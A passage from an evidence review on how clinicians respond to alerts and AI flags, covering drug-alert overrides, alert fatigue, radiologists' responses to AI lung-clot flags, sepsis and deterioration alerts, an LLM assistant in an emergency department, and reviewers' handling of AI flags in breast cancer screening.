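| One health system, allergies, inpatients | 81% | over 96% |

A hospital that tracked only override rates would see no difference between the Boston allergy and kidney alerts. It might turn off both and lose the kidney warnings that prescribers most needed to read.

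### Defining and measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but they rarely define it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review of reviews, Ray, Wilson and colleagues found a working definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews. That one review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which measures clinicians' exposure to alerts, not their response. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

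Ray and colleagues propose a different measure: a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after controlling for other causes. The fall must last because a busy winter can also distract clinicians for a few weeks. Nobody has yet validated the measure. The researchers suggest testing whether such falls follow increases in the number of irrelevant alerts, and whether clinicians report overload or distrust at the same time.

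The rate of appropriate responses depends on which alerts a hospital includes. In the Seoul study, only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant. Because dismissing an irrelevant alert counts as appropriate, the overall rate could stay high even after physicians had stopped reading the alerts. A hospital would do better to track responses to relevant alerts alone, but at the proportion found in Seoul, reviewers would have to examine nearly 1,400 alerts to find 100 relevant ones.

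Clinicians may also override good alerts for reasons other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues point out that prescribers may underestimate one type of risk, or that the alert may explain it badly. A clearer statement of the danger might then help, whereas showing fewer alerts would not correct the misjudgement and could remove warnings that patients need. Fatigue is a more likely explanation if clinicians override every type of alert at a similarly high rate. The Boston prescribers were more selective. They overrode 85% of suggestions to substitute a drug covered by the patient's insurance plan, compared with 53% of alerts overall, but they still often overrode the kidney alerts.

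### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue may come from overload or desensitisation, which call for different remedies. Overloaded clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss relevant alerts among the irrelevant ones. Desensitised clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, and could try to reduce desensitisation by changing an alert's appearance or retiring it after a time.

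*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both on records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers could not review that many alerts for relevance, so they counted an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

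Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits they had in a year made no difference to acceptance. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall further.

The 30% reduction applies again with every extra reminder, so the total number of accepted reminders can fall as a system shows more of them. If *n* is the number of reminders per visit and *c* is a constant, then:

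reminders accepted per visit = *c* × *n* × 0.70ⁿ

The result is 0.98*c* for two reminders, 1.03*c* for three, 0.96*c* for four and 0.71*c* for six. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit, which is close to the peak. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders, so the formula illustrates the size of the association and cannot predict the effect of adding a fourth reminder. They also found, contrary to the overload explanation, that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, possibly because they had more patients with complex illnesses and many prescriptions.

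To look for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month they were introduced. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, which may have occurred because patients who come late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. This was a weak test, because the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year and may have stopped paying attention to them before the new ones appeared. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which fits desensitisation.

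Neither test established whether the overrides were wrong. A clinician who ignores a repeated alert may have already addressed it for that patient the first time. A smaller study of interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner, provides more direct evidence for overload, because expert reviewers judged whether each override was appropriate. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

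Clinicians describe both mechanisms. For the 2026 study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals. Some no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it without reading the rest, and one compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Several had become more careful after a mistake or a change of role, but returned to the old habit when nothing else went wrong for a while. These accounts are close to desensitisation, while other doctors' complaints that alerts took too much effort to interpret are closer to overload.

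Newton and colleagues also found that doctors dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. But some doctors said that an alert they overrode within moments had still made them think about the drug. A log of clicks would show that alert as ignored, so interviews can reveal effects that the large studies of records cannot. Interviews with twenty volunteers can't show how common each experience is, though, and doctors may not remember alerts they failed to notice.

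### Radiologists and lung-clot alerts

Radiologists responded far more readily to AI alerts about clots in the lung. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied scans taken between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of one academic health system. The sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. It flagged 10.7% of the scans taken after that, and radiologists confirmed 84% of the flags. When the software found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time.

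The software was supposed to bring urgent scans forward, but most alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. They therefore worked mainly as a second opinion during the reading. The radiologist could hover over the alert to see the suspect image, or ignore the alert and finish the report.

The rejection rate for flagged clots fell from 30% to 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. Disagreement with the AI's negative results stayed at 2% to 3% throughout. Besides learning and automation bias, the researchers offer a third explanation for the fall: hospitals may reward agreement with the AI because it reduces the risk of a missed clot and a lawsuit. To separate these explanations, experts would have to reread a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the first radiologist's reading. Radiologists who had learned would reject fewer true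 clots over time but continue to reject false ones, while those who had become biased would accept more of the false ones.

With about 11 flags per 100 scans, an 18-point fall in the rejection rate should add roughly two diagnosed clots per 100 scans, whether the extra diagnoses are right or wrong. The researchers saw no discernible rise in the overall diagnosis rate, but monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, which could have hidden one. The share of scans from emergency departments also grew from 56% to 75% after the software arrived. Changes in the patients or in the flags may therefore explain part of the apparent change in radiologists' behavior.

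Individual radiologists continued to differ widely. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Among those who disagreed most, at the 95th percentile, it fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much for a time and then returned to their own judgement. Chance probably also explains part of the spread. The software produced about 6,700 flags for 187 radiologists, an average of 36 each over several years, so one radiologist's rate for a single year may depend on a few scans.

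Experience did not predict how often a radiologist rejected a flag. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. The use of the alert itself had a less obvious effect:

- Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the flags.
- Those who hovered over about 26% agreed with 91%.
- Those who hovered over about 45% agreed with 81%.

The researchers think the first group largely bypassed the alerts, while the last group examined them closely enough to find reasons to reject some. Both groups rejected alerts at the same rate, but a hospital would want to encourage close examination and discourage bypassing.

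Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag. On 65% of those scans the radiologist and the AI agreed there was no clot, and on 31% they agreed there was one. These figures don't reliably show how many rejections were mistakes, because they come from a few dozen patients at most, whose doctors had some reason to order a second scan. A clot found weeks later may also be new.

### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

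Clinicians can achieve little by responding to alerts from a poor model, and sepsis alerts are an example. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the then-current version on patients at their own hospital. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a physician who dismissed an alert would usually have been right. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, whom physicians would not have found even by investigating every alert.

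A 2026 study found a much better outcome with another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates how likely a patient is to decline rapidly. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes how RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, introduced the index at 11 hospitals after a pilot at its main one. During the pilot, according to Becker's Hospital Review, staff checked how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, then made them less sensitive. They set three alert levels, with red for scores of 60 or more.

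Red alerts go to the rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who come to the patient's bedside, as well as to the nurse or physician already in charge. Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, and that a red score sends a message to the team's mobile devices. The software sends no message if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving only comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

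Among the 23,132 high-risk patients in RWJBarnabas Health (2026), rapid response teams attended during 25.3% of hospital stays before the change and 37.5% after it. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. This is a 24% reduction in the odds of death, or 18% after adjusting for differences in the patients' risk.

Since the hospitals compared patients before and after the rollout, other improvements in care could have contributed. The hospitals trained staff and added alerts to the record system at the same time, and the researchers credit the combination. The study therefore did not isolate the effect of sending alerts to a separate team. After the rollout, nearly two-thirds of high-risk stays still passed without a rapid response. Some of those patients did not need one, but a hospital cannot determine from deaths alone how many alerts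 its team should have acted on.

Studies of other systems also suggest that alerts work better as part of a planned response. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, found mixed results for AI decision support, with a clear difference between systems built into clinical work and those that only delivered passive alerts. In a US study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with a system built into clinical work. In another study, machine learning prompted clinicians to talk with patients about serious illness, and the share of documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

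### A language-model assistant in the emergency department

An accurate system is of little use if physicians stop opening it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, an assistant built on several large language models. The trial included 1,138 patients. For four weeks, physicians in one unit of a busy emergency department could consult SHAKED while a parallel unit worked as usual. Expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients.

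Use nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, each additional hour reduced the odds that a physician would open the assistant by 28%. At that rate, a physician who consulted it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would consult it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so the assistant did not speed up their care.

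Yesil attributes the fall within shifts to exhaustion. Tired physicians may well give up an optional tool first, but later hours can also bring more patients, interruptions and unfinished cases. Ancker and colleagues found that yearly workload had no effect on responses to alerts, but a yearly total cannot show how busy a particular shift was. Some physicians may have tried the assistant because it was new and then decided they did not need it, which could explain the decline over the four weeks.

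The physicians still used the assistant for some tasks. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology. They may have kept using it where it saved them effort. Using the assistant also differed from answering an alert, because physicians had to ask for its help. Physicians may be least likely to use an optional assistant late in a shift, when they are tired and more likely to need a second opinion.

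### Changes to alerts

Hospitals have tried several ways to improve how clinicians respond to alerts, but most studies measured how often clinicians clicked "accept" rather than whether patients received better care. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, 18 reported on these attempts. Common approaches were showing only the more serious drug interactions and taking the patient's laboratory results into account. For example, a warning that two drugs together can raise potassium could appear only if the patient's potassium was already high.

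**Retiring alerts.** Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could fall that much without any change in how carefully the pharmacists read alerts. Suppose they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital removes 500 alerts that they always override, they still accept 70, but they now override 430 of 500, or 86%. The pharmacists would have 500 fewer interruptions, but patients would benefit only if the pharmacists then read the remaining alerts more carefully.

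**Suppressing repeats.** Ancker and colleagues recommend showing fewer repeats of the same alert for the same patient. A clinician who was wrong the first time might then get no second warning. Repeat warnings had almost no effect in their data, though, because clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. But an old alert may become relevant if the patient's condition changes. The six-hour limit at RWJBarnabas is a compromise, since the team can receive a new alert later the same day.

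Grading alerts into tiers by severity lets a hospital interrupt clinicians only for the most serious. The RWJBarnabas hospitals are the strongest example because deaths fell there, but they introduced the tiers alongside other changes, so the fall can't be attributed to the tiers alone. The benefit also depends on where a hospital sets the thresholds. A patient whose score rises quickly from 20 to 55 stays below the red level, and the researchers are now studying alerts for such rapid rises.

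Nurse practitioners in Ancker and colleagues' study were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted fewer than 1%. They may follow guidelines more closely, or they may learn more from the warnings because they have less training in pharmacology. This suggests that an alert useful to one profession may be redundant for another. It does not show that tailoring alerts to roles works, because all the clinicians used the same system and nobody checked which of them responded correctly.

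**Filtering by machine learning.** A model can learn which alerts a prescriber usually overrides and hide similar ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, reports that filtering alerts this way, tiering them and requiring a reason for overriding serious ones have each proved feasible in single-site studies. Feasibility doesn't show that a filter trained on overrides hides the right alerts. The Boston prescribers overrode kidney and allergy alerts at the same rate, so a filter trained on their choices would hide both, although most of the kidney overrides were mistakes. To avoid this, developers would need to train the filter on expert judgements of which alerts were right, and those are scarce.

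### Which view the evidence favours

Probability matching, which Ancker and colleagues mention, could explain why radiologists accepted most clot flags while prescribers dismissed most drug alerts. It means responding to a signal about as often as it has proved worthwhile. This saves effort, but clinicians miss correct warnings. If 10 of 100 alerts are correct and a clinician responds to 10 without being able to tell which are correct, the clinician will on average act on only one of the 10 correct alerts.

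The evidence favours the researchers who doubt that clinicians' vigilance is a dependable safeguard, at least where a treating clinician receives many alerts and few are useful. The Boston prescribers missed at least a third of the alerts that deserved a response, if the reviewed sample was typical. But radiologists confirmed most clot flags, and more patients received a rapid response when a dedicated team got a limited number of alerts, so the evidence does not support a general claim that clinicians ignore alerts. The RWJBarnabas result gives some support to the view that software should detect problems and people should investigate them, but it also shows how much that arrangement depends on staff being free to respond.

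## Whether reviewers settle flagged disagreements correctly

A clinician who responds to an alert still has to decide whether it is right. Breast screening offers the best evidence on how well clinicians do this, because biopsies can confirm a cancer and programmes can follow women for years. The largest study is PRAIM, the German study of safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues collected its results from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

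### The German safety-net alert

A case passes through up to four steps:

1. The AI scores the examination beforehand. A score above a strict threshold triggers the safety net, but nothing appears on the screen yet.
2. The radiologist records a result, and the alert appears only if that result is normal.
3. The radiologist rejects the alert, or accepts it and changes the result to suspicious.
4. After an accepted alert, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

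The first reading is not completely independent of the AI, because the software also tags the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as normal in the radiologist's worklist. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination therefore knows that the AI has not cleared it, but not whether it is one of the few that the AI rates highly suspicious.

At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 women, with these results:

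| Stage | Women | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 | |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 100% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 24% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 9% |

In the 1,726 cases that triggered the safety net but produced no alert, the radiologists using the software had already called the images suspicious.

About one in 11 of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis. In the earlier worked example, which had a much looser threshold, the figure was roughly one in 60. The radiologists and the conferences together dismissed three-quarters of the alerts. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group.

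These figures don't show whether radiologists dismissed the right alerts. They rejected 1,156 alerts and accepted another 536 for women who were not then recalled. Most of these women would have had no further tests unless the other reader had found something suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues waited at least 200 days for each woman's records, long enough to document a cancer found after a recall. But a cancer that everyone dismissed may cause no symptoms for longer than that, or may be found only at the next screening. The researchers plan to look for such cancers after two to three years.

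The share of rejected alerts that concerned a real cancer could considerably change how well the radiologists appear to have done. The alerts they accepted led to the detection of 204 cancers. If 1% of the rejected alerts concerned a real cancer, the radiologists dismissed about 12 cancers and accepted 94% of those the AI had correctly flagged. If the figure was 10%, they dismissed about 116 and accepted only 64%.

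A Norwegian study suggests that such alerts include some cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied a different AI to past images and looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. For 8.1% of these cancers, the screening examination had an AI score in the highest 1%. A safety net with that threshold would have raised an alert for each of them, but the study did not check whether the AI had marked the right place.

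PRAIM also recorded disagreements in the other direction, where the AI tagged an examination as normal but a radiologist found it suspicious. Radiologists sent 8,032 such cases to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 of the women. Of those recalled, 20 had cancer, or about one in 95. Radiologists who overrode a normal tag were seldom right, but the programme would have missed those 20 cancers at screening without them.

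After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without. The 204 cancers found after accepted alerts come to 0.8 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed these cancers without the alerts, but the second reader may have independently flagged a few of them.

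An accepted alert that leads to a cancer diagnosis does not always benefit the woman. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. DCIS made up 17% of the cancers found without AI. Treating DCIS that would never have spread harms the woman, and the researchers don't yet know how many such cases there were.

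The radiologists also chose, case by case, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted the detection rates for these choices but could not adjust the acceptance rate. Radiologists who avoided the software for doubtful cases might have rejected more or fewer alerts if they had used it.

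### Arbitration at two London centres

Warren and colleagues could check the dismissed cases because they used past mammograms and already knew what had happened to the women over the next 39 months. They compared two ways of reading mammograms from 45,602 women. In the first, two people had read each mammogram. In the second, Google's AI replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, with an average of more than 13 years' experience, then worked in pairs to settle 8,732 cases from both arrangements, following their own centre's rules.

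Each pair first looked at the current images and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion together, and decided whether to recall the woman. Their decisions did not affect any patients.

| | AI and one reader, before arbitration | After | Two readers, before arbitration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
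| Sensitivity: cancers originally found at screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Sensitivity: interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity: cancers found at the next round | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

The figures before arbitration count a woman as recalled if either reader recommended recalling her. Using the AI as the second reader spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall.

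The pairs also kept most of the cancers that the original readers had found at screening. This test favours people, because earlier readers had already noticed and acted on these cancers. The interval and next-round cancers are a harder test, since the original process had missed all 371 of them. The AI and the first reader together flagged 124 of these, compared with 51 for two human readers. After arbitration the totals were 31 and 21, so the AI's advantage shrank from 73 cancers to 10. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with this AI did not lead to earlier detection, although overall accuracy was no worse than with two people.

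### The 93 overruled cancers

The pairs decided not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 appeared at the next round. Experts not involved in the arbitration had recorded the true position of the cancer for 84 of the women.

| Where the AI's marks lay | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other marks | 24 |
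| On the cancer, with other marks elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

Earlier mammograms may explain some of the decisions. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, but for 50.5% of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI as second reader. When the pairs had earlier images of an overruled cancer, they said the images had changed their decision in 65.7% of cases. The AI analysed only the current images. A lack of change is a good reason to dismiss a flag, but some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged.

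The pairs were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases involving the AI. This is limited evidence of why they rejected the flags, because readers are likely to be dissatisfied with a flag they have just rejected, whatever their reason.

The pairs were right far more often than wrong when they dismissed a flag. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags, and cancers made up 3.9% of all the flags they overruled. If cancers also made up 3.9% of the rejected German alerts, the German radiologists dismissed about 45 cancers and kept roughly four in five of the cancers the AI flagged. The share of cancers among the rejected German alerts could be higher, because the German threshold was stricter and each alert was more likely to be right.

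For cancers that screening had originally missed, the reviewers were no better than chance at recognising a correct flag. The AI had flagged about 105 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs of reviewers overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%. They overruled 74% of the flags on women who stayed free of cancer.

### Distrust or faint signs

One explanation is that the readers trusted the AI too little. Xi and Golden (2026) lean towards this view in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. They work at Google, which made the AI, and write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" its correct decisions. They call for research on building trust among experts and on explaining the AI's results.

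The readers had doubts about the AI. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 respondents said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that are often harmless, and 12 thought it was unreliable for cases with earlier images.

The design of the AI's display may have added to readers' doubt. The marks carried no score, so a strong suspicion looked the same as a weak one. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false marks per case, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A reader who has dismissed one mark as a harmless calcification may take the next less seriously. And since 93% of the arbitrated cases were free of cancer, readers had good reason to expect any given flag to be false.

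Alternatively, the signs may have been too faint, or the marks too badly placed, for anyone to act on. For the 36 women whose cancer the AI had not marked, the readers were right to reject the region it did mark. Recalling these women might still have led to the cancer, because further tests often cover more of the breast, but only by luck. Xi and Golden count these cases among the AI's correct decisions because the women did have cancer.

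Other studies have also found that AI can mark the wrong place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew about the later diagnosis re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers and still found no sign of cancer in 19. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covered patients with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers. The AI rated 10 of 18 interval cancers as at least moderately suspicious, but it marked the actual cancer in only 3 of them. Surgical scars make images harder to interpret, so that result may not apply to most women.

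Distrust of the AI doesn't explain most of the loss, because readers also dismissed most of the good flags that came from colleagues. With two human readers, arbitration lost 59% of the interval and next-round cancers that at least one reader had flagged. With the AI as second reader, it lost 75%. Distrust could explain the difference, but so could the misplaced marks, or the AI flagging fainter cancers than people do.

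de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, recorded readers' reasons during actual screening in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram and settled any disagreement as usual. Only then did the software show the AI's result, and only if the AI would have recalled a woman whom the readers had not. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. Two or three readers reviewed each of these cases and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer.

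The readers gave mostly specific reasons for not recalling women. In 53.6% of cases they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, in 30.2% the marked region looked benign, and in 7.0% the AI had marked calcified blood vessels. A careful reader would give such reasons, but like the reasons prescribers enter for overriding a drug alert, they don't prove that the decision was right. The three-year follow-up that could test them is not complete.

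The Aberdeen readers were also willing to change their minds. For four of the 11 cancers, an arbitration panel had already decided against a recall. The AI's flag prompted another review, which corrected the panel's mistake.

On balance, faint signs and misplaced marks explain more of the London losses than distrust does. Distrust is most plausible for the 24 women for whom the AI marked only the cancer, and possible for the 20 for whom it also marked other areas. An experiment could separate the explanations by showing readers identical marks and attributing them at random to an AI or a colleague. EDITH, a large British trial of AI in breast screening, may provide evidence from live screening. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the news that the trial will begin recruiting patients.

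### A specialist's second look in the United States

American programmes usually have one reader per mammogram, so readings can disagree only if the AI provides a second one. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied a system that 109 outpatient sites in four states introduced in 2022. All the authors were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth, which makes the system.

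While the radiologist reads the images, the AI marks suspicious regions and rates the examination at one of four levels of suspicion. If the radiologist decides against a recall but the AI's score is above a set threshold, the case goes to a breast-imaging specialist for a "Safeguard Review". A specialist who agrees with the AI discusses the case with the original radiologist, who makes the final decision.

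Under the new system, 16,763 of 208,891 examinations (8.0%) went to a specialist. The sites found 5.58 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 4.59 in the months before. The recall rate rose proportionally less, from 10.6% to 11.1%, so a larger share of the recalled women had cancer.

*Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) compared generalist and specialist radiologists in the same rollout. The full study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, covered 577,742 examinations and 95 radiologists, 60 of them generalists and 35 with specialist training in breast imaging. The generalists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the rollout and 4.99 after it. The specialists' rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76, a difference that could be due to chance.

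The generalists also recalled more women, 10.4% compared with 9.06%. The researchers acknowledged that radiologists who knew about the Safeguard Review might have changed their recall decisions because of it (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). A generalist who expects a specialist to check any suspicious case they call normal may prefer to recall the woman at once. The review could then raise detection without the specialist seeing the case.

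Neither study separates the effect of the specialist's review from that of the AI shown during the first reading. Louis and colleagues say they could not, because the same examination could pass through both stages and the radiologists knew about both. An earlier experiment allows a rough estimate. With the AI's marks but no second review, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 89.6%, so they found about 11% more cancers. Detection in the rollout rose by 21.6%. If the marks had the same effect in practice, they would account for about half of that gain and the second review for the rest. But experiments of this kind often differ from daily work, and radiologists at the sites may have improved for other reasons between the two periods.

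The figures give a rough upper limit on the reviews' yield. The rise in detection was about 207 additional cancers. Even if specialist review found all of them, the specialists examined at least 80 flagged cases for each extra cancer. An editorial in *Radiology* raised concerns about the review's efficiency, Hall reports.

Neither study followed the women for interval cancers. As in Germany, it is therefore unknown how many flagged cancers the specialist or the original radiologist dismissed.

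### Checks on signed CT reports

The Cross-Check programme that Chekmeyan and colleagues studied raised only 46 flags among more than 111,000 CT scans, and 26 of them correctly identified a missed finding. It achieved this by leaving out most real differences of opinion, because a radiologist who opened the AI's result and rejected it, rightly or wrongly, never triggered a review. The 26 misses were oversights by radiologists who had not considered the AI's finding, so they don't show that the AI is right more than half the time when a radiologist has considered its finding and disagrees.

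Virtual Radiologic (vRad), a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, uses a broader check, which its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, described to AuntMinnie. It covers five conditions that lead to especially costly malpractice claims when radiologists miss them, including bleeding in the brain and clots in the lung. After a radiologist signs a report, a language model helps determine whether the report mentions the condition, and software compares the result with the AI's reading of the images. If they differ, a second radiologist examines the case and sends it back to the first, who decides whether to amend the report.

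Unlike Cross-Check, this procedure covers cases in which two competent readings really conflict. Strong gave no figures on how often the second radiologist agreed with the AI, or how often the first then changed the report, so the procedure's accuracy is unknown.

### How the designs compare

The programmes differ in who reviews the flag, when people see the AI's result and how many cases it flags.

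| Programme | Who reviews the flag | When the AI's result appears | Cases reviewed | Flags that led to a confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Eisemann and colleagues | The original radiologist, then a conference if the radiologist accepts | After a normal result | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| London, Warren and colleagues | A pair of readers | At arbitration | 11.6% | Not comparable, because human readers raised some of the flags |
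| Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues | Two or three readers | After routine double reading | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| United States, Louis and colleagues | A specialist, then the original radiologist | During the first reading | 8.0% | About 1.2% at most |
| Cross-Check, Chekmeyan and colleagues | A quality-assurance reviewer | Available earlier, but unopened | 0.04% | 57% |

The last column is only a rough guide. A German alert could appear before the second reader had seen the case, so it could be credited with a cancer that the second reader would have found anyway. In Aberdeen, all the human readers had finished, so only the cancers they had missed were left to find.

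**Who reviews.** The German radiologists reviewed alerts that contradicted their own decisions and accepted almost half of them. None of these studies gave the same flags to both the original reader and a fresh one, so they can't show which decides better. A clear weakness of the German arrangement is that the original radiologist alone settled more than half of the alerts. Programmes could measure the risk of wrong rejections by sending a random sample of rejected alerts to the consensus conference. In the German programme, sampling one in ten would have added about 116 cases across 12 sites in 20 months.

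The American system deals with this weakness by giving the original radiologist a colleague's opinion as well as a mark on an image. But the radiologist can still refuse, and the benefit depends on having specialists available.

**When people see the AI's result.** In Germany, London and Aberdeen, the first reader decided without seeing a suspicious rating from the AI. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this limits automation bias, and Strong gives the same reason for vRad's practice of showing the AI's result only after the radiologist has signed the report. At the American sites, the first radiologist could see the AI's marks from the start. A flag sent to the specialist there usually concerns a region that the first radiologist had seen marked and dismissed, so asking that radiologist again without new evidence would achieve little. The studies do not isolate the effect of timing, because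 the programmes also differed in their software, readers and thresholds.

A strict threshold makes each flag more credible but leaves more cancers unflagged. In the Norwegian data, the top 1% of AI scores contained 8.1% of the interval cancers, and the top 10% contained 38%. Flagging ten times as many women would bring fewer than five times as many of these cancers to a reviewer. The London results suggest that reviewers would then dismiss most of them.

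Flagging more cases did not always find more cancers. Ng and colleagues estimated that a strict threshold in their Hungarian programme would find 0.5 to 1.3 extra cancers per 1,000 women while sending fewer than 3% of cases for another review. Aberdeen found one extra cancer per 1,000 women and reviewed 12.4% of cases. The populations differed, but the comparison gives programmes a reason to start with a strict threshold and loosen it only if follow-up shows that reviewers recognise the cancers in the additional flagged cases.

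Some programmes might consider removing the reviewer instead. Warren and colleagues mention sending women straight to recall when the AI is very confident. In Germany, recalling every woman with an alert would have meant 2,233 recalls instead of 541. This would have found the cancers among the dismissed alerts, but unless there were many such cancers, most of the 1,692 extra women would have had unnecessary tests.

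The evidence on flagged cases therefore gives moderate support to clinician review. Its defenders expected people to dismiss the false flags and keep most of the true ones. In London, reviewers dismissed most false flags and kept most of the cancers that were visible enough for earlier readers to have found, but they failed on the early, faint cancers for which the AI promised the greatest gain. The women whom reviewers recalled in Germany had cancer far more often than women recalled in the usual way, and those recalled in Aberdeen had it about as often. These studies show little sign that fear of liability or automation bias made reviewers accept too many flags, since follow-up in London revealed many cancers that reviewers had dismissed too readily. The results also fit the proposal that software should detect and people should investigate, because the German and Aberdeen programmes found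 extra cancers only after the AI had selected a small group of women for another look.

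## Whether clinicians notice a wrong AI answer that nothing flags

Every review described so far began with a disagreement. The German radiologists recorded a normal result before any alert appeared, and the London pairs saw only cases that at least one reader had wanted to recall. Many other systems show the AI's answer at the start or while the clinician is reading the images. If that answer is wrong and the clinician adopts it, the two agree, so the case isn't sent for review.

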